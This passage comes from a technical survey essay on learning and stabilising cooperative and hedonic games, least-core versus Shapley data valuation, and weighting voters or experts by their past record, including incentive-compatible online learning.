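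In a network flow game, a single path carries as much as its narrowest pipe, so the learner can give each pipe the largest flow seen on any sampled path through it. If a path through pipes a and b carries 3 and one through a and c carries 5, it estimates 5 for a, 3 for b and 5 for c, which reproduces both samples. For larger coalitions, the flow is the smallest of several sums, one for each possible bottleneck. A polynomial-time learner that could fit such minimums could also fit logical formulas made of several "or" clauses joined by "and", which is impossible unless NP = RP.

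Weighted voting games are easy to learn when there is one vote, because the learner only has to find a plane that separates winning coalitions from losing ones. With two votes, the learner must find a pair of planes such that exactly the winning coalitions are on the right side of both, which is NP-hard. MC-nets use rules such as "if players 1 and 2 belong but player 3 doesn't, add 7". Learning them is at least as hard as learning logical formulas of the "or of ands" type, which researchers believe to be intractable.

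Even after a game is learned, it can be hard to stabilise by the 2015 route. If some pair weights are negative, finding a core division of an induced subgraph game is NP-hard even when every weight is known. The direct method avoids this problem because it doesn't require a division that satisfies every coalition.

### When there is nothing to pay with

A hedonic game has no money, and players care only about which coalition they are in. An outcome is a partition of the players into coalitions. It is stable if no group of players would all strictly prefer to be together. In *Learning Hedonic Games*, Sliwinski and Zick (2017) found that whether such a game can be learned is independent of whether it can be stabilised.

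In one learnable class, a player's value for a coalition is the sum of their values for its other members. Suppose five such players sit in a circle, each values the next player at 2 and the previous one at 1, and D supplies only neighbouring pairs. If everyone values non-neighbours at −4, no partition is stable, because in any partition at least one of the five neighbouring pairs would rather leave and form its own coalition. If those values are zero or positive, keeping all five together is stable. The samples are identical in both cases, so an algorithm can't determine from them whether to propose a partition or report that none is stable.

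Fioravanti, Flammini and colleagues (2023) show in *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* that bottom-responsive games can be stabilised even though they can't be learned efficiently. Players in these games judge a coalition by the subset of it they would most like to avoid. The dimension of this class is at least 2^((n−1)/2) for n players, or more than a million for 41 players, which is too large for efficient learning. To stabilise a game, they discard sampled coalitions in which someone would rather be alone and build a partition from the rest.

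A designer who can use payments knows exactly what each player will receive. Without payments, a partition may put players in coalitions that no sample covers, so nobody knows how satisfied those players will be.

### The least core as a price for data

*If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (Yan and Procaccia, 2021) applied the same idea to machine learning. The players are the examples a model trains on, or the features it uses, and a coalition's value is the accuracy of a model trained on that coalition alone. The standard way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which gives each player its average marginal contribution when players join one at a time in random order.

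Since the core may be empty, Yan and Procaccia use the least core, the set of divisions of v(N) that minimize the largest shortfall of any coalition. When Ada, Ben and Chen earn $75,000 together, the Shapley value gives them about $31,700, $26,700 and $16,700, which leaves Ada and Ben about $11,700 short of the $70,000 they could earn as a pair. Under the least core, they get about $38,300, $28,300 and $8,300, and no coalition is short by more than about $3,300.

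Their algorithm solves the least-core program for sampled coalitions only. With a sample of order (n + log(1/δ))/ε², at most a fraction ε of coalitions, measured under D, are short by more than the true least-core amount. The guarantee is more useful here than in the firm's case because the analyst can train a model on any coalition and so can choose D. If D is uniform, the guarantee holds for all but a fraction ε of coalitions.

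The nucleolus, a stricter solution, minimises the largest shortfall, then the second largest, and so on. Yan and Procaccia proved that the number of sampled coalitions needed to approximate it grows at least as fast as 2^(n/3), where n is the number of players. When the players are 200 training examples, 2^(n/3) is about 10²⁰.

They also argue that the least core suits payments better, because paying a group of data suppliers too little gives them a reason to withdraw. This argument is good when the players are suppliers but weak when they are individual emails or images, which can't withdraw. Their computational argument is less convincing. They cite Balkanski and colleagues' result that uniform samples can't approximate the Shapley value in some games, but an analyst who can choose the coalitions isn't limited to uniform samples. Procaccia's own 2015 paper called the Shapley value easy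 to approximate in that situation.

In the main experiment, Yan and Procaccia ranked 200 synthetic training examples and 600 images of dogs and fish, removed the highest-ranked 5% at a time, and retrained the model. A good ranking makes accuracy fall quickly. Each method could evaluate between 5,000 and 50,000 coalitions, far fewer than the 2.17 million and 11.05 million that the two Shapley algorithms needed to converge on the synthetic data. The least core did clearly better than both Shapley algorithms on the synthetic data and slightly better than the stronger one on the images.

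Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated the work and confirmed that a small sample of coalitions approximates the least core well and that the least core has an edge in finding the most valuable examples. But on the images that edge was only about half a percentage point of accuracy, and with 5,000 coalitions the Shapley algorithm did better. On the synthetic data, measuring the effect of removing each example did about as well as either method, which suggests that the test was too easy.

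Two other claims were harder to reproduce. Yan and Procaccia had reported that clean examples receive a larger share of the total value as the rest get noisier. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado found that the share hardly changed, in an experiment they had to redesign because the original code also flipped labels. They couldn't reproduce the result on finding mislabelled emails when they used accuracy as the score. With two other scores, the least core did find the emails, but the Shapley algorithm did at least as well. They also doubt that either method can be used to set prices, because most values are close to zero and rankings can change from one training run to the next.

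### Data valuation in 2025 and 2026

The Shapley value is still the default for valuing data. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, formally defines data value as the Shapley value and describes substitutes that need less computation, including asking a language model to estimate an example's worth. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the Shapley value to the preference data used to align language models. Comparisons with the least core remain mixed. In *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024), the least core identified more important training data on some data sets, and the Shapley value did so on another.

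An example with a high Shapley value may not be worth choosing. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026) describes a data set divided into groups, where any one example from a group is as good as the whole group. If one group of ten is worth slightly more than each of ten other groups of the same size, its members have the ten highest Shapley values. Choosing those ten gives about a tenth of the value of choosing one example from each of ten groups.

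*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) uses the least core to divide credit among the creators of documents that a language model draws on for an answer. Its method repeatedly looks for coalitions that the current division underpays and adds them to the linear program, instead of sampling all the coalitions in advance. On one set of questions with 32 documents each, this matched Yan and Procaccia's method with about 2,200 model calls instead of 8,192. However, both methods left some coalitions underpaid by about 64% of the total reward. Large shortfalls are unavoidable when two separate sets of documents can each answer the question, because either set could earn the whole reward alone, but at least one must get half or less.

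The least core has a clearer advantage in finding data that is harmful only in certain combinations. In *Seeing Through Distractions*, Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026) added a red marker to every dog picture and some cat pictures in a training set, so that the marker became a sign of a dog. They found that the Shapley value often gives such misleading features more credit than the least core does. The Shapley value averages over all contexts, including those where most of the picture is hidden and the marker does little damage.

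Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, illustrate this with six players. Four are useful, contributing 6, 8, 12 and 14, plus a bonus of 60 when all four are present. The other two contribute 5 each, but the presence of either of them removes the bonus. The Shapley value assigns each of these two +3, while the least core assigns them a total of −20. The usual tie-breaking rule splits that total into −10 each, but a solver without such a rule returned +5 and −25.

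Only one coalition, the four useful players by themselves, reveals the harm. If a sample contains every other coalition but misses that one, the least core assigns each harmful player +5. In their experiments, Kera and colleagues also found that sampling made harmful players harder to identify, even when it still identified the useful ones well. They propose using every coalition and a faster approximation of the nucleolus, which is practical only when there are few players.

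## Weighting voters by their past record

Haghtalab and colleagues propose giving voters more weight if they have supported good choices in the past. Their examples include engineers choosing prototypes, investors choosing companies and film studios choosing scripts. The group's members stay the same, but the alternatives can be different every time. The group already has a voting rule, and the scheme only determines how much each ballot counts.

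Sweden's 1866 system weighted voters by wealth and gave some up to 5,000 votes, and a Belgian system of the late 19th century gave extra votes to educated and wealthy men. Haghtalab and colleagues call these silly attempts to weight voters by merit and argue that the quality of past votes is a better measure. Their argument is reasonable for an engineering firm, where nobody has a right to an equal say over prototypes. It is much weaker for political elections, because voters disagree about what a good outcome is, and whoever defined the loss would in effect choose which voters to reward.

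*Online Temporal Voting* (2026) studies methods that change a voter's weight based on whether they approved of past winners, regardless of how well those winners turned out.

### Measuring a voter's record

After each election, every alternative has a loss between 0 and 1. A voter's loss is the loss of the alternative that the rule would elect if every ballot were identical to that voter's. Under plurality, this is the loss of the voter's first choice. Under a randomized rule, it is an expected loss. Randomized Borda, for example, elects each alternative with probability proportional to its Borda score. If every ballot is a > b > c, it elects a with probability 2/3 and b with probability 1/3. If a has loss 0 and b has loss 0.6, a voter with that ballot therefore has a loss of 0.2.

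The benchmark for regret is again the best single voter over all T rounds. With full feedback, the losses of all alternatives become known, as when investors can look up how the companies they rejected have done. The engineering firm gets only partial feedback because it sees only the loss of the prototype it built.

Treating voters as experts and using a standard learning algorithm doesn't quite work, because a small change in the voters' weights can change the winner and cause a large change in the loss. In the standard problem, the learner's expected loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses, so a small change in the weights makes a small difference. Suppose a weighted majority chooses between a, with loss 0, and b, with loss 1. If the weight of the voters who prefer a falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, the winner changes from a to b and the loss rises from 0 to 1, while the weighted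 average of the voters' losses rises only from 0.499 to 0.501.

### Giving one voter all the weight

Haghtalab and colleagues avoid the jump by giving all the weight to a single voter in each round. Their scheme draws this voter at random, choosing voter i with probability proportional to exp(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is the voter's total loss so far and η is a learning rate. It then applies the voting rule. This is Hedge, a standard algorithm for the experts problem, with voters as the experts.

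The regret is at most (ln n)/η + ηT/2. With a higher learning rate η, the scheme finds the best voter sooner but reacts more to chance results. The bound is smallest at η = √(2 ln n / T), where it equals √(2T ln n). For 10 voters and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.021 and the bound is about 215, or 0.02 per round. At this learning rate, if one voter's total loss is 100 lower than another's, the scheme is about 8.5 times as likely to draw that voter.

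With partial feedback, the scheme has to estimate the losses. If it draws a voter who had probability p and the winner has loss ℓ, it adds ℓ/p to that voter's total and nothing to anyone else's. Suppose p is 0.2 and ℓ is 0.6. The voter's total goes up by 3 one time in five and by 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct loss of 0.6. EXP3, the standard algorithm for partial feedback, uses the same correction but requires the drawn voter's expected loss. Under a randomized rule, the scheme has only the loss of the alternative that happened to win, but Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the estimate is still right on average.

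These estimates are noisy, especially for voters with a low probability, and the noise raises the bound to √(2Tn ln n), or about 679 for 10 voters and 10,000 rounds. For the firm's eleven engineers, ten years of quarterly votes (40 rounds) give a bound of about 46, which is uninformative because the regret over 40 rounds can't exceed 40.

The scheme wastes some information. If several engineers put the winning prototype first, the firm knows they all had the same loss under plurality, but the scheme updates only the weight of the engineer it drew. Updating all their weights, with the loss divided by their combined probability, replaces the n under the square root with m, the number of alternatives. With three alternatives, the bound falls from 679 to about 372 in the first example and from 46 to 24 for the firm.

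The guarantee covers every voting rule, but only because the scheme lets one randomly chosen voter decide each round instead of using the rule to combine ballots. If ten engineers prefer a and the eleventh prefers b, the firm may still build b.

### Weights without a lottery

Voters would probably prefer weights that depend only on their records. But with a deterministic voting rule, such weights can guarantee low regret only if the rule elects the same alternative whenever the voters are unanimous, regardless of what they agree on, and no sensible rule does that.

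The proof uses an adversary who can work out the weights in advance. The adversary picks two rankings, each of which would elect a different alternative if every voter submitted it. The adversary gives one ranking to the first voter and the other to everyone else, then assigns loss 1 to the alternative that wins under the current weights and loss 0 to all the others. The group therefore loses 1 in every round, but at least one voter's own ranking would have elected a different alternative, with loss 0. The average loss of the n voters is thus at most (n−1)/n a round, and the best voter does at least as well as the average, so the regret over T rounds is at least T/n. With 10 voters and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at least 1,000.

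The bound is weaker for large groups only because the adversary splits the voters unevenly. If the adversary instead gives each ranking to five of the ten voters, at least five of them lose nothing in each round, and the regret is at least T/2, or 5,000.

Deterministic weights do work with randomized scoring rules, which elect each alternative with probability proportional to its score. Suppose one voter has weight 0.7 and ranks a > b > c, and another has weight 0.3 and ranks c > b > a. Under randomized Borda, the weighted scores are 1.4, 1 and 0.6, so the winning probabilities are about 47%, 33% and 20%. Drawing one voter by weight and applying the rule to that ballot alone gives the same probabilities. The group can therefore use the probabilities from the earlier scheme as fixed weights and get the same regret bounds. The argument applies to any distribution over unilaterals, which are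 rules that draw one ballot in proportion to its weight and pick the winner from that ballot alone.

Haghtalab and colleagues anticipate the objection that this only moves the lottery from the weights to the rule. They reply that a randomized rule can be strategyproof, meaning that no voter can get a better expected result by misreporting their ranking, while reasonable deterministic rules can't be. The reply isn't very strong, because if the scheme draws one voter and the rule elects that voter's first choice, nobody can gain by lying in that round either.

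Rules that favour a Condorcet winner are again a problem. A randomized rule is probabilistically Condorcet consistent with gap δ if a Condorcet winner's chance of election is always at least δ higher than any other alternative's. Randomized Copeland elects each alternative with probability proportional to the number of pairwise contests it wins, counting a tie as half a win. With 4 alternatives, the scores add up to 6, a Condorcet winner scores 3, and no other alternative scores more than 2, so δ is 3/6 − 2/6 = 1/6.

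Here the adversary makes the voters with the most weight, who together hold just over half the total, rank a first and b second. Everyone else ranks b first and a second. Alternative a gets loss 1, b gets 0 and the others get 1/2. The rule favours a, but the voters who prefer a are at most a slight majority by headcount. With 20 equally weighted voters, 11 prefer a, and the group's expected loss is 0.583 while the average voter's is 0.508. Whatever the weights, the gap between these two losses is at least δ/6 in every round if there are at least 3/δ + 2 voters. For 4 alternatives and 20 or more voters, the regret is at least T/36. This lower bound is about 278 after 10,000 rounds, not much above the lottery's upper bound of 245 for 20 voters, but after a million rounds it is 27,778, compared with 2,448 for the lottery.

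Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that these results are a reason to prefer randomized Borda to randomized Copeland. But if every engineer ranks ten prototypes perfectly, randomized Borda chooses the best one only 20% of the time. Randomized plurality would always choose it, but that rule amounts to picking one engineer at random, with probability proportional to weight, and following their first choice.

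### Competing with the best weighting

The best single voter can be a very weak benchmark. The table shows how often eleven engineers would pick the better of two prototypes if they made their mistakes independently. The last column uses the best possible weights.

| Engineers' accuracy | Best engineer alone | Equal votes | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven 70% | 70% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
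| One 90%, ten 60% | 90% | 81.4% | 90.6% |

In the first group, a scheme that draws one engineer per round has almost no regret but makes about 3,000 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, while a simple majority vote would have made about 780. In the second group, keeping records is worthwhile, but nearly all of the benefit comes from listening to the best engineer.

A natural remedy is to compare the scheme with the best fixed set of weights. Haghtalab and colleagues note that their negative results also hold for this benchmark, as does the positive result for distributions over unilaterals. Under those rules, the group's expected loss is always a weighted average of its members' losses. This property makes deterministic weights work, but it also means that no weighting can beat the best voter. Haghtalab and colleagues leave open which other rules allow randomized weights to compete with the best weighting.

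For weighted majority with full feedback, a counting argument gives an answer in principle. Different sets of weights often elect the same winner in every case, and with eleven voters there are fewer than 2¹²¹ sets that differ in the winners they elect. Running Hedge over these sets instead of over the voters gives a regret of at most about 1,295 in 10,000 rounds. In the first group, this would mean at most about 2,080 mistakes, well below the best engineer's 3,000. But no computer could track that many sets individually.

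The problem is easier if each voter has a fixed accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich (2014), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study a rule that earlier researchers had proved optimal when there are two equally likely answers and voters make mistakes independently. The rule gives weight ln(p/(1−p)) to a voter who is right with probability p. A 90% voter gets 2.20 and a 60% voter gets 0.41, so one 90% voter outweighs five 60% voters but not six. Exponential weights, by contrast, would eventually give the 90% voter nearly all the weight.

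A group has to estimate these accuracies from past votes. A voter who has been right three times out of three would get an infinite weight if the group treated that record as the voter's true accuracy. Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight for short records, the observed accuracy minus 1/2, but it can't take full advantage of one outstanding voter. If the group instead starts from a prior belief that every accuracy is equally likely, the voter with three correct answers gets a weight of ln 4, or about 1.4. Precise weights need long records. For eleven voters with 70% accuracy, the theory requires about 32,000 past votes each to get every weight within 0.1 of its correct value with 95% confidence, while a normal approximation gives a little under 4,000. The assumption that voters make mistakes independently is a bigger worry, because engineers who read the same market report will tend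 to make the same mistake.

Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, make the same criticism of the single-expert benchmark and propose an algorithm that learns the weights over time. It estimates each expert's accuracy, raises the estimates slightly, computes the best weights for them, and holds a weighted vote. Its regret relative to the best weights grows like √(nT log T). With nine language models answering school mathematics problems, it reached 92.7% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for a standard algorithm that searches the space of weights directly. The method assumes that accuracies stay fixed, an assumption the adversarial model was meant to avoid. It also has to consider every pattern of right and wrong answers, and there are more than a million patterns with 20 experts.

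### Voting to gain weight

When past votes determine future influence, voters have a reason to consider how each vote will affect their record. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, studied this problem for experts who forecast the probability of an event. If an expert's loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, an expert who thinks the event has a 49% chance maximises their expected weight by reporting 0. If a second expert is certain that the event will happen, the two experts' true beliefs together clearly favour it, but the algorithm receives a 0 and a 1, which is a tie. Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved that, with this loss, no natural algorithm can make the average regret vanish.

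The squared distance removes the problem if experts care only about their own weight. But Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) argue in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that an expert's influence depends on their share of the total weight. If experts care about that share, standard algorithms reward misreporting even with squared distance.

The same thing can happen with votes. Suppose the eleven engineers start with equal weights and choose between two prototypes, a and b, exactly one of which will succeed. The firm uses exponential weights tuned for 40 rounds. Ten engineers vote for a, and the eleventh thinks a has a 52% chance of success. If the eleventh engineer also votes for a, their share of the weight stays at 9.1% whichever prototype succeeds. If they vote for b, their share rises to 12.4% if b succeeds and falls to 6.6% if a does, so their expected share is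 9.4%. An engineer who wants influence should therefore vote for b whenever their confidence in a is below 57%.

Freeman and colleagues fix this with an update that multiplies each expert's share by 1 − η(own loss − weighted average loss). The shares still add up to 1, and an expert's expected share now falls linearly as their own expected loss rises, so they gain nothing by gambling. In the example, the eleventh engineer does best to vote for a. The regret is at most 2√(T ln n), or about 303 for 10 voters and 10,000 rounds, compared with 215 for Hedge. The update would also work with randomized scoring rules, since the group's expected loss is still the weighted average of its members' losses.

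With partial feedback, their truthful algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3). Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024) proved in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* that this particular algorithm can't do better in the worst case.

These guarantees assume that experts think only about the next round. An engineer might accept a lower share next quarter for a better chance of leading the group in five years. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, solved the problem for experts who look any distance ahead. Before each round, their mechanism redraws all the experts' penalty points. For every past round, it picks one expert at random and gives that expert a point with probability 1/2 + loss/4. The expert with the fewest points makes the next forecast. A forecast affects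 only the expert's own chance of a penalty for that round, so honest forecasting gives the expert the best chance of being chosen in every future round. With full feedback, the regret grows roughly like √(Tn), provided the experts regard the rounds as independent.

Exact honesty may matter less when there are many rounds. According to *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023), earlier work showed that a standard algorithm is already nearly truthful for forward-looking experts. Over T rounds, they never gain by misstating their beliefs by more than an amount of order 1/√T. This protects the firm, with 40 votes in ten years, much less than a platform with thousands of rounds.

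Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, apply track-record weights to the human feedback used to fine-tune language models. Workers compare two model answers, for instance about whether a road is congested, and report how likely it is that a given one is correct. The platform raises or lowers their weights once sensor data shows which answer was correct. Hao and Duan prove that their mechanism makes honest reports optimal and keeps regret to order √T, whereas regret can grow in proportion to T if the platform takes the median report. The platform has to check reports against a fact, so the method doesn't extend to feedback about which of two answers people prefer.
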